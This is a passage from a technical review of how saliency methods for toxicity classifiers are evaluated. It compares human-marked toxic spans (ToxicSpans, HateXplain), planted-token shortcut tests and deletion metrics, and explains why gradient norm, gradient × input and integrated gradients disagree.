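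Five people marked each of 87 comments for this test. Kappa was 0.65 on the 31 comments that all five found toxic, 0.55 on the 51 that a majority found toxic, and 0.48 on all 87. The original raters had found all 87 toxic, but most of the new readers disagreed with them on 36.

The SemEval-2021 Task 5 competition used 10,629 comments from the same collection, but far fewer of them have no toxic span. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) counts 43 such comments among the 690 in the trial set and 485 among the 7,939 in the training set, about 6 per cent of each. In the test set of 2,000, the share is 19.7 per cent. Leaving out comments without a toxic span can't fully explain the difference, because the competition has about 4,000 fewer of them than ToxicSpans but only about 400 fewer comments overall. The organisers must have combined the raters' marks differently or used marks from other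 raters.

Neither paper explains the difference, but the number of raters is a likely cause. In their overview of the competition, Pavlopoulos and colleagues report two to seven raters per comment in the trial and training data, and three to seven in the test data. If a comment has two raters, a word that only one marked has half the votes. If half was enough to keep a word, many comments would keep a span that the ToxicSpans rule would remove. This would fit the higher share of empty comments in the test data, where every comment had at least three raters. It would also fit the longer gold spans in the competition's training data, which average 13 characters, compared with 7 in ToxicSpans.

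Most gold spans in the training data are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. But the marking is uneven. The test comment "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has no gold span, and *You Only Prompt Once* (2023) describes a comment whose gold span covers "stupid" but not "idiots".

*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) introduces a later dataset whose annotators could mark an entire sentence as toxic when no single word was responsible. This keeps indirect toxicity in the data, but a saliency map would have to highlight every word in such sentences to match their annotation.

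### HateXplain

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three annotators label each of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators also named the community under attack and highlighted their rationale, the parts of the post on which they had based the label.

A rationale can include words that are not insulting. Someone who labels a post as hate speech against refugees may highlight "refugees", because the target is part of what makes it hate speech. A ToxicSpans rater is looking for rude words, so they have less reason to highlight it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues marked every word in ToxicSpans that had appeared in a HateXplain rationale, they did only slightly better than random marking. They attributed this to hate speech being a narrower category than toxicity, but the difference in instructions may have contributed.

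The labels behind the rationales are sometimes doubtful too, and a rationale for a wrong label is a poor standard for judging a saliency map. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a classifier disagreed with HateXplain's label, and found 335 of the labels problematic. They reviewed only disagreements, so this proportion isn't an error rate for the whole dataset.

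### Measuring the overlap

The competition scored highlights with character-level F1. Let Y be the set of characters that the method highlights and T the set in the gold spans:

precision = |Y ∩ T| / |Y|

recall = |Y ∩ T| / |T|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of highlighted characters that are in the gold span, and recall is the share of gold characters that the method highlights. In the test comment "Youre an idiot.", the gold span is "idiot", which has five characters. If a method highlights "an idiot", which has eight characters including the space, precision is 5/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.77. Highlighting only "Youre" gives an F1 of 0. The final score is the average F1 over all comments, usually expressed out of 100.

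The formula doesn't work for comments without a gold span, so for these a method scores 1 if it highlights nothing and 0 otherwise. For the comment about the "piece of trash", a map that highlights "trash" scores 0.

This rule greatly affects the results. A method that always highlights something can score at most 80.3 on the competition's test set. On ToxicSpans, where nearly half of the comments are empty, a method that never highlights anything would score about 45. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes a span tagger that highlighted words in 295 test comments with no gold span, which lowered its score by almost 15 points.

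F1 also treats all characters alike. An annotator who marks "piece of crap" includes "of" and two spaces, which a saliency method is unlikely to highlight. Pluciński and Klimczak (2021), in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, found that spaces made up 9.5 per cent of the marked characters in the training data. They improved their tagger slightly by filling one-character gaps between highlighted words.

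### Saliency against word lists and trained taggers

In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues compared saliency with other ways of finding toxic spans, using both datasets. They trained BERT to separate toxic from non-toxic texts without showing it which words people had marked as toxic. They scored the tokens with the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.

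They rescaled the scores in each text to add up to 1 and highlighted every token above a cut-off. They tried 23 cut-offs between −0.05 and 0.5 and kept the one whose highlights agreed best with annotated texts. The saliency methods therefore needed some annotated data. A site without any would have to guess the cut-off, and its highlights would probably agree less well with people's.

The competing methods were a BERT span tagger, several published word lists, and a list that Schouten and colleagues built from the marked texts by keeping words that occur mostly inside toxic spans. The table gives F1 on toxic texts. In the last two columns, the training data and the cut-off came from the other dataset.

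| Method | SemEval, trained on SemEval | HateXplain, trained on HateXplain | SemEval, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 53.6 | 44.1 | 33.2 | 39.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 57.6 | 54.0 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 33.7 | 27.3 | 17.5 | 27.2 |
| LIME | 45.9 | 40.6 | 17.6 | 23.5 |
| List built from marked texts | 59.8 | 64.7 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
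| Best ready-made list | 46.1 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| BERT span tagger | 64.4 | 74.9 | 25.7 | 42.7 |

When training and test data came from the same dataset, integrated gradients was the best saliency method, but it scored 7 points below the tagger on SemEval and 21 points below on HateXplain. The gap may be wider on HateXplain because its annotators often mark words that name the target of an attack. The tagger can learn this from examples, whereas a saliency method highlights those words only if the classifier responds to them.

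Integrated gradients also beat the plain gradient on both datasets, the reverse of what Bastings and colleagues found with planted words in BERT.

The list built from marked texts also beat every saliency method. In the competition itself, the best such list scored 65.0 and the winning team scored 70.8. A list contains no information about any classifier, so its score shows how much agreement is possible just from knowing which words people usually mark.

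The cross-domain results favour lists even more. The ready-made lists weren't built from either dataset, so their performance didn't drop, and the highest score on each dataset came from one of them. The short and long versions of Wiegand and colleagues' list each beat every trained method on both datasets, so the result wasn't just luck in picking a list for each one. On average, the saliency methods kept 62 per cent of their original performance, the taggers 50 per cent and the lists built from marked texts 34 per cent. On SemEval, integrated gradients now scored higher than the tagger.

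The fall in the saliency scores has at least two possible causes, and F1 does not distinguish between them. The classifier may respond to different words in unfamiliar text, or the cut-off from one dataset may be too strict or too lenient for the other.

### Highlights on harmless comments

A site also receives non-toxic comments, in which a method should highlight nothing. Under the F1 rule, a method's score on these texts is the percentage in which it highlights nothing. Schouten and colleagues added non-toxic texts from Civil Comments because the SemEval data has none. Integrated gradients scored 20.4 on these texts and 7.0 on normal HateXplain posts, so it highlighted something in about 80 and 93 per cent of them, respectively. The plain gradient scored 26.8 and 5.5.

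The rescaling contributes to this. If the scores in every text add up to 1, a harmless comment has the same total saliency as an abusive one, so some of its words are likely to exceed the cut-off.

Raising the cut-off helps, but at a cost. Schouten and colleagues also tuned it for combined performance on toxic and non-toxic texts:

- On SemEval, the score of integrated gradients on non-toxic texts rose from 20.4 to 70.7, while its score on toxic texts fell from 57.6 to 53.2.
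- On HateXplain, the non-toxic score rose from 7.0 to 40.2, but the toxic score fell from 54.0 to 34.3.

A better option is to highlight words only in texts that the classifier labels toxic. On non-toxic texts, integrated gradients with this gate scored 94.7 on SemEval and 81.3 on HateXplain. On toxic texts, its score stayed about the same on SemEval, at 57.9, but dropped to 46.7 on HateXplain, where the gate also blocked highlights in toxic posts that the classifier missed.

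The gate works less well when its classifier was trained on a different dataset. A classifier trained on HateXplain kept about 96 per cent of the non-toxic SemEval texts free of highlights, but it missed so many toxic texts that the best ready-made list's score on them fell from 46.1 to 23.4. A classifier trained on SemEval allowed highlights on about half of the normal HateXplain posts. The ready-made lists still had the best combined score in both tests, but on SemEval they led integrated gradients by only 37.6 to 36.3.

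### Missed words

Schouten and colleagues read 450 of the cross-domain errors behind these scores, 75 for each approach on each dataset, to see what kinds of mistakes they were. They doubted the gold label in 40.9 per cent of the HateXplain errors and 23.5 per cent of the SemEval errors, because it left out toxic words or included harmless ones. Some of the highlights counted as errors were therefore probably good.

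Saliency mostly erred by highlighting too little. It missed explicitly toxic words in more than a third of its errors on each dataset, more often than the lists or the tagger did, and it had the lowest rate of wrong highlights. It highlighted nothing at all in 372 of its 1,091 errors on HateXplain and 1,209 of its 1,710 on SemEval. Wrong highlights were the main problem for the word lists only on SemEval, where they occurred in 77 per cent of the errors. Many came from matches inside harmless words, such as "ho" and "lame" in "somehow blame". On HateXplain, the list mostly missed words, slightly more often than saliency did.

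Pluciński and Klimczak also found many missed words, especially with attention weights and to a lesser extent with SHAP. They suggest that a model may concentrate on one very toxic word because that word is enough to classify the comment as toxic. If a comment contains both "stupid" and "idiots", a map that highlights only one of them may describe the classifier correctly but still lose about half of the recall. They argue that the few most toxic words may be enough for a moderator, but leaving out the other marked words lowers F1.

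Splitting words into tokens causes other mismatches with the words people mark. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares gradient × input, integrated gradients, attention and LIME on HateXplain and on posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The gradient methods often highlighted fragments of words, which could pick out the offensive part of a compound. LIME worked with whole words and often missed parts of compound slurs, but it overlapped most with the annotators on the Hinglish posts when each method highlighted a fixed number of words. The results also varied with the dataset and the rule for turning scores into highlights.

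### Marked words in news articles

Tan and colleagues studied which news articles attract toxic comments. Human judges marked the most important words in each of 1,000 articles, and each method highlighted as many words as the judges had marked, which avoided the cut-off problem. The hit rate is the share of the judges' words that a method found.

| Method | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.549 |
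| Size from the norm, sign from gradient × input | 0.543 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.467 |
| Gradient × input | 0.430 |
| Word weights of a separate linear model | 0.382 |

The gradient norm did best even though it has no sign, while gradient × input did worse than deletion.

Tan and colleagues concluded that gradients are valuable because the norm outperformed deletion. That is reasonable if the aim is to show editors words they will recognise as controversial, but the result is harder to interpret as evidence about the model. Deletion directly measures how much the prediction changes without a word, so the norm must have found some words that the judges considered important but whose removal changed the prediction less than removing other words did. However, deletion can understate overlapping effects, as it did in the earlier comment with two insults.

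The judges had the difficult task of guessing what would provoke other readers. When two groups rated how likely articles were to attract toxic comments, their agreement was low (kappa of about 0.23). An insult in a comment is usually easier to identify than a provocative word in a news report, so these hit rates may not apply to comments.

### A more accurate classifier with worse highlights

A better classifier can produce highlights that agree no better with people. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found an example when they trained BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, to classify whole comments. They then highlighted the words with the highest attention weights.

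BERT was the better classifier. Given one toxic and one non-toxic comment, it scored the toxic one higher about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the BiLSTM. But the BiLSTM's highlights matched the marked words better, with an F1 of 57.7 on ToxicSpans, compared with 49.1 for BERT's. A method that never highlighted anything would score only about 4 points lower than BERT. The BiLSTM came close to a similar network trained on marked words, which scored 58.9.

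BERT may have relied on subtler evidence than the words people marked. Its attention weights may also be a poor record of what it relied on, because Pavlopoulos and colleagues took them from the last layer, where the numbers at each position already contain information from other words. The F1 score is compatible with both explanations.

Accuracy and agreement can also improve together. After training on 80,000 more comments, the BiLSTM ranked the toxic comment higher 94 per cent of the time, and the F1 of its highlights rose to 58.8.

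In the competition, SHAP applied to BERT scored 59.9, while LIME applied to a much simpler linear classifier scored 59.2. Two very different classifiers can therefore produce highlights that agree with people's almost equally well, probably because most gold spans are common insults, which a simple classifier can also learn.

### Indirect toxicity, over-weighted words and diffuse highlights

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined individual maps from integrated gradients and SHAP. Unlike averages, these show what a moderator would see in a particular comment. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 20,000 texts from Civil Comments. On 4,000 test comments, the model flagged 118 harmless ones and missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones. The study is qualitative and doesn't compare the maps with the words people marked, but it describes patterns that help explain the low agreement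 between the two.

Many of the missed comments were indirectly toxic, and they were often rhetorical or depended on context. Dhara and Sheth report that these comments received weak scores spread over many words. Those scores may accurately describe the classifier. If it rates a sarcastic comment as barely toxic, its output may be close to its output for the baseline, which leaves integrated gradients little to distribute among the words. The map then correctly shows that no word raised the toxicity score much, but it doesn't help a moderator find the insult.

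People sometimes mark words as toxic in comments where no single word is offensive. Schouten and colleagues give the example of a post complaining that some people "all look like identical blow up dolls". If a classifier misses the insult, its saliency map will not match the annotators' marks, even if the map is faithful to the classifier.

Over-weighted words appeared mainly in comments that the classifier wrongly flagged. Dhara and Sheth found that SHAP sometimes concentrated on a single swear word or political term, even when the comment was not toxic. One of their examples is "'Lady' Hillary sure enjoys looking down on us poor, deplorable masses". Some readers would call this toxic, so the label is debatable. But if the classifier did react to one political word, a map that highlights the word is useful because no annotator would have marked it.

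The diffuse highlights came mostly from integrated gradients, which spread its scores over more words than SHAP did. Dhara and Sheth interpret this spread as greater sensitivity to context, but note that it makes the maps harder to read. The only integrated-gradients scores they print are for a comment that the classifier correctly labelled non-toxic, with a probability of 0.997. The highest scores were 0.221 for "away", 0.195 for "war" and 0.165 for "to".

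It's hard to see why "to" should make a comment less toxic. The classifier may respond to the word, or the score may come from the choice of baseline, which in the earlier example with mask tokens gave scores to words that had no effect. A wide spread of scores therefore doesn't prove that the classifier used the context. Running the classifier again without "to" would test this more directly.

### When annotators disagree

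The comparisons so far assume that each comment has one correct set of words, but annotators often mark different words. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between annotators as the number of words both had marked, divided by the number at least one had marked. The average was 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for a Portuguese dataset of Instagram comments about politicians.

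One HateXplain post calls supporters of immigration "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hate speech and highlighted words such as "immigration", "islamic" and "progressives", but not "idiot". The third labelled it offensive and did highlight "idiot". The annotators seem to have marked different words because they objected to different things in the post.

A majority vote removes "idiot" from the gold rationale, although it is the only ordinary insult in the post. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* keeps every word that any annotator marked, so "idiot" would count. A saliency map that highlights only "idiot" would therefore have a precision of 0 under majority vote and 1 under the any-annotator rule. Muscato and colleagues also used soft rationales, which score each word by how many annotators marked it.

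The measure of agreement matters as well. Muscato and colleagues compared several, including these two:

- IoU-F1 uses the overlap between highlighted and marked words, usually counting a text as a match if the overlap is at least half.
- AUPRC does not need a cut-off. It measures how consistently the marked words rank above the unmarked ones, using precision and recall at every possible cut-off.

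On HateXplain, the correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC across models was 0.01, so a model's score on one measure was almost no help in predicting its score on the other. On the Portuguese data, the correlation was 0.35. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model on HateXplain would pick a different one depending on the measure, since one had an IoU-F1 of 0.141 and an AUPRC of 0.745, while the other had 0.495 and 0.239.

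This is possible because a method can rank the right words first but highlight far too many, or highlight roughly the right set but rank the words within it badly. The correlations come from only about ten model configurations, so their exact values are uncertain. The highlights all came from attention weights, and Muscato and colleagues leave gradient methods to future work. But gradient scores have to pass through the same cut-offs, so they can have the same problem.

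People's ratings of the finished highlights were inconclusive. Five people rated the highlights on 40 HateXplain posts from 1 to 5 for whether they made sense. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The raters also judged faithfulness, meaning whether the highlights reflected what had influenced the model, and three of the five gave the highlights on this joke a 4. But they had seen only the text, the highlights and the predicted label, and people cannot judge faithfulness from these, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue.

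### What agreement reveals about the classifier

Agreement well above chance is some evidence that the classifier responds to the words people mark as toxic. The BERT model in Schouten and colleagues' study learned only from labels for whole texts, and the marked words were used only to choose the cut-off and similar settings for its highlights. On the competition's test set, integrated gradients scored 57.6, while random marking scored 12.2.

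F1 doesn't show whether the classifier relied mainly on those words, because it doesn't take the classifier's output into account. In the earlier comment about the mayor, a map that highlights only "idiot" would get a perfect score whether or not the classifier relied on "gay".

In Muscato and colleagues' results on HateXplain, the model with the highest comprehensiveness, meaning the largest fall in confidence when the highlighted words were deleted, had the second-lowest IoU-F1 of the ten, a measure of overlap with the annotators' highlights. Another model's highlights matched the annotators' much better, but deleting them reduced its confidence less. Developers can also train a classifier to produce highlights that match people's, as ToxiTrace does for Chinese, so high agreement may partly reflect that training.

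Low agreement is even harder to interpret. The classifier may have relied on unexpected words, the saliency method may have misrepresented the classifier, the cut-off may have been wrong, or the annotators may have missed something. For example, Ebert and colleagues' classifier learned to treat certain Wikipedia notices as harmless. A faithful saliency map for those notices would highlight "redirect talk:", which no annotator would mark as toxic. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) accordingly uses human rationales to evaluate plausibility, without assuming that they show what caused a prediction.

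The words annotators mark can still help developers decide which comments to investigate. If a saliency map highlights "gay" where the annotators marked "idiot", deleting each word in turn can show whether the classifier or the map is at fault.

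## Tests with planted words of known importance

Comparing highlights with the words annotators marked can't show which saliency method is most faithful, and the methods can contradict one another. Bastings and colleagues show a sentence from a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score of any token from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. All four scores are for the same BERT classifier, so a developer who suspects that it reacts to people's names would not know which method to believe.

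Bastings and colleagues therefore built a test with a known answer by planting invented words in the training data.

### How the test works

The planted words act as a shortcut, a rule that predicts the label in the training data but is unlikely to hold elsewhere. Classifiers also learn shortcuts from real data. For example, earlier research found that when a film review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT largely ignored the rest of the text.

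The invented tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", never occur in the original data. The researchers inserted them at random positions in real texts and labelled each text according to the shortcut, regardless of what it said. "Thanks for fixing the #1 timetable" would count as toxic, and an abusive comment containing "#0" would count as harmless. They added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20 per cent larger.

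They tried three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label by itself.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another invented token, "contoken", is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" and "#1" both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also put one of the tokens by itself into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged, so a classifier that reacted to that token alone would make mistakes during training.

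The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. They trained one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, then tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. Across three datasets and three shortcuts, BERT classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Ordinary toxic or friendly words therefore could not explain the near-perfect results. Training on the mixed data lowered average accuracy on the unmodified test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

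For the token in context, every test text contains "contoken", so a classifier that ignored it and used only "#0" or "#1" would also score 100 per cent. The lone tokens in the training data discourage this, but the accuracy figure can't rule it out.

Finally, each saliency method ranked the tokens in the test texts. Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted, where only the top token counts for the single-token shortcut and the top two count for the others. A precision of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that the method always finds one planted token and misses the other. The mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens, so the best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

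### Results on toxicity data

One of the three datasets was a set of Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic. The table gives precision on these comments for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The integrated gradients figures were computed with the logit and the baseline that worked best for each network, which was mask tokens for BERT and zeros for the LSTM.

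| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

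For BERT, the gradient norm was almost perfect at finding the planted tokens. Its lowest precision on any dataset was 0.87, for tokens in context in full-length film reviews. It was the only method that reliably found both tokens of a pair, which suggests that BERT did respond to "contoken". LIME matched it on single tokens, but needed thousands of runs of the classifier, while the gradient norm needs one backward pass.

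For the LSTM, the order of the methods largely reverses. When a single token was planted, integrated gradients and gradient × input ranked it first in every comment. The gradient norm did so in only 37 per cent of comments, though it often came close, with a mean rank of 2 for the token. The norm did worse on pairs. On tokens in context, its precision was 0.54 but its mean rank was 26, so it typically found one token and ranked the other far down the list. Integrated gradients usually found both.

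A method that finds single tokens may not find pairs. In the LSTM trained on full-length film reviews, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 for single tokens but only 0.35 for tokens in context.

### Settings that change the result

Small choices in setting up a method made as much difference as the choice of method. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking their norm lowers precision for BERT on the Wikipedia comments from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.46. The Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute values worked equally well for BERT. Bastings and colleagues think averaging explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found planted single tokens only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

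Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline, and on whether it explained the logit or the probability. These are the precisions for BERT on the Wikipedia comments with 100 points on the path, in the order single token, token in context, ordered pair:

| Baseline input | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 |
| Mask tokens | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.29 |
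| Padding tokens | 0.36, 0.46, 0.18 | 0.16, 0.37, 0.12 |

No baseline was best in every test. On short film-review sentences, padding tokens did better than mask tokens for the single-token shortcut (0.79 against 0.71), but on full-length reviews they did far worse (0.28 against 0.99). Using 1,000 points instead of 100 hardly changed the results on the Wikipedia comments. A developer who doesn't already know which words matter has no obvious way to choose among these settings. The gradient norm avoids most of this problem because it has no baseline or path.

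### Why gradient × input may fail on BERT

On the short film-review sentences, gradient × input ranked BERT's single planted token first 29 per cent of the time, but the token's mean rank was 17. Its average rank in the other 71 per cent must therefore have been about 24th. These sentences average only about 20 tokens, although BERT's tokeniser splits some words further, so the planted token was often at or near the bottom of the list. A signed score puts the words that seem to count most strongly against the prediction there. In a toxicity classifier, a map like this could show the word that made a comment toxic as making it less toxic.

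One possible reason, which Bastings and colleagues did not test, is layer normalisation. This step subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the results by the standard deviation. It turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1), so the original list's magnitude is lost. BERT normalises its embeddings this way right after adding information about each token's position.

If making an embedding longer or shorter doesn't affect the output, the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding, so their dot product, gradient × input, is zero. The gradient can still be large, so the gradient norm still works. The LSTM has no step that removes the effect of embedding length, which would explain why gradient × input did well there.

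In practice the score isn't exactly zero, because the layer adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved how much of the total gradient × input score survives the step:

share that survives = constant / (constant + variance)

If the constant is a thousandth of the variance, only about 0.1 per cent remains. A remainder this small could still produce the strange rankings. The planted token has the longest gradient, so it may also have the largest remainder, and if the sign of that remainder is more or less arbitrary, the token will rank sometimes at the top and sometimes at the bottom.

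The same idea would explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine BERT tests. Along the path from zero to the text, the embeddings change only in length. If length has no effect, the gradient keeps the same direction and is only larger nearer to zero. Averaging these gradients multiplies every token's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same however many points the software uses. A path that starts from mask tokens also changes the direction of the embeddings, and for single tokens that baseline did better on all three datasets.

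Ali and colleagues propose fixing this by treating the layer's scaling factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Applying this fix to the BERT classifiers with planted words would directly test this explanation. Bastings and colleagues hypothesize instead that the networks differ because BERT's residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. That might explain why the gradient norm works better on BERT than on the LSTM, but not why gradient × input works worse.

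### Why annotators' words favour a different method

In the comparison with annotators' words, which also used a BERT classifier, integrated gradients beat the plain gradient on both datasets. The two results can both be true, because the annotator comparison measures plausibility while the planted-word test measures faithfulness, and the tests score the maps differently.

Planted tokens differ from the words in ordinary comments in that they always push the classifier towards the label it chooses, so a method can ignore the sign of a word's effect without scoring worse. Words in an ordinary comment can push in opposite directions. Suppose that in the invented comment "Thanks for trying, but you are an idiot", "thanks" lowers the toxicity score and "idiot" raises it. The gradient norm may highlight both words, correctly showing that the classifier is sensitive to both. Integrated gradients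 would give "thanks" a negative score and highlight only "idiot", the word annotators would mark.

The rule for choosing how many words to highlight also matters. Bastings and colleagues counted only the top one or two tokens, because they knew how many they had planted. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* instead used a cut-off on each token's share of the total score. The gradient norm gives nearly every token some positive score, so in a comment of 50 tokens the decisive word might rank first with only 0.06 of the total, and a cut-off of 0.1 would exclude it. The way the software reduces each token's gradient to one number could also affect the results, given how much averaging hurt BERT's.

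A site that wants highlights its readers will recognise therefore has reason to prefer integrated gradients. The gradient norm is the better method to try first when a developer wants to know whether a BERT classifier depends on one or two particular words.

*GECOBench*, a benchmark with known answers, complicates this advice. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia plot summaries and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". They trained BERT to tell the versions apart, so only the gendered words could reveal the label. Integrated gradients did best on every BERT model they trained.

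Their measure was the share of the total score that falls on the right words. Suppose a sentence has nine words, one of them gendered, and a method gives that word 0.2 and the other eight 0.1 each. The gendered word ranks first, so precision is perfect, but its share of the total is 0.2. The gradient norm could therefore do well on precision and badly on share of the total. The benchmark also defines the right words by their statistical link with the label, without checking that BERT relied on all of them.

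One of its results agrees with the planted-word test. Gradient × input was among the best methods on a small network with a single attention layer, trained from scratch, but not on BERT. Wilming and colleagues attribute the small network's generally better explanations to its lack of gender bias from earlier training. But the two networks also differ in architecture, so this result can't separate the effect of architecture from that of bias.

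### Newer models

Later studies have changed both the test and the model, so none is a direct repeat. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, studied Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters that generates text one token at a time. They used a second model to rewrite the highest-ranked tokens of a text, instead of planting words, until Gemma changed its answer. They judged a method better if it required fewer changes.

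The test rewrote tokens in the order given by each method until the model changed its answer or half the text had been rewritten. On short film-review sentences, a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task reached that point after 32 to 36 per cent of the tokens with the gradient norm, 40 to 42 per cent with gradient × input, and 44 to 46 per cent with either integrated gradients or a random order. Full-length reviews produced the same ranking of methods, but on news articles all the methods were close to random. The differences also mostly disappeared in a general instruction-following version of Gemma that had no training on the task.

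This supports the gradient norm for a newer type of fine-tuned classifier. It is weaker evidence against integrated gradients, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and only five points on the path, far fewer than the method usually needs.

Developers already use these scores on models that Bastings and colleagues didn't test. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) presents a tool that offers the gradient norm and gradient × input for Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2. The results for BERT and the LSTM are a reason to test each new architecture separately.

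Researchers still plant cues to test explanations. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses them to test a gradient-free explanation method on classifiers that take both an image and a text. Planting a line beginning "Site:" in the text raised the text's share of the explanation from 41 to 73 per cent. With its stricter threshold, the method flagged 74 per cent of the planted text cues and raised no false alarms on inputs without a cue. The original protocol didn't measure false alarms.

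### Limits of the test

Bastings and colleagues measured precision only on texts that contained a shortcut. High precision in this test therefore doesn't mean that the top-ranked word in an ordinary comment determined the comment's score.

The planted tokens are also unusually easy to find. They have no meaning outside the experiment, and they predict the label perfectly whenever the shortcut applies. A real word such as "gay" is only loosely associated with toxic labels, and its influence depends on the words around it. A method that finds "#1" in 99 per cent of comments may detect this weaker influence much less often.

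Even a perfect result does not show how the planted words interact. When the label depends on the order of two planted words, "#0" and "#1", the gradient norm highlights both but does not show that swapping them would reverse the label.

The researchers trained each classifier only once, so the results don't show how much precision would vary between training runs. The gap between 0.99 and 0.41 is similar across three datasets and unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences might be. The networks were small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters for BERT and 5 million for the LSTM, and all the texts were in English.

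None of the shortcuts involved more than two tokens, so the test does not cover toxicity that depends on a whole sentence. Bastings and colleagues chose word-level shortcuts partly because highlights can display them, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

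## Tests that delete or replace the highlighted words

Tests with planted words show whether a saliency method can find a cause that researchers added, but the people running a site need to know what their classifier relied on in ordinary comments. Deletion tests compare the classifier's scores with and without the highlighted words, so they work on any comment.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

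The usual measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for models that mark the words behind their predictions. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to its original label, x the full text and r the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

In an invented example, a classifier gives "Go home, you pathetic liar" a toxicity probability of 0.94. One saliency map highlights "pathetic" and "liar", and another highlights "home" and "you".

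| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability of them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pathetic, liar | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| home, you | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

A good map has high comprehensiveness. It also has low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone should leave the probability almost unchanged. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Comprehensiveness is negative if the classifier becomes more confident without the highlighted words.

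Both measures depend on how many words the map highlights. Highlighting the whole comment gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 without locating anything, so methods can be compared fairly only if they highlight the same number of words. *ERASER* either uses the average length of the human rationales in the dataset or averages over several lengths, deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. The average also counts the text with nothing deleted, so the total is divided by six. If the five deletions lower the probability by 0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the average is 1.80 / 6 = 0.30. In a 20-word comment, the largest deletion removes ten words, far more than most displays would highlight.

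*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested the words people mark (human rationales) on models ranging from logistic regression to RoBERTa and found that they don't necessarily have good sufficiency or comprehensiveness. A saliency map that matched the annotators perfectly could therefore fail a deletion test.

### Whether the decision changes

A stricter test for moderation decisions is whether removing the highlighted words brings the comment below the site's threshold. Comprehensiveness doesn't measure this, because a large fall in the score can leave the decision unchanged and a small one can reverse it, as in the earlier threshold examples. A more useful figure for a site would be the share of held comments that drop below its threshold when the highlighted words are removed.

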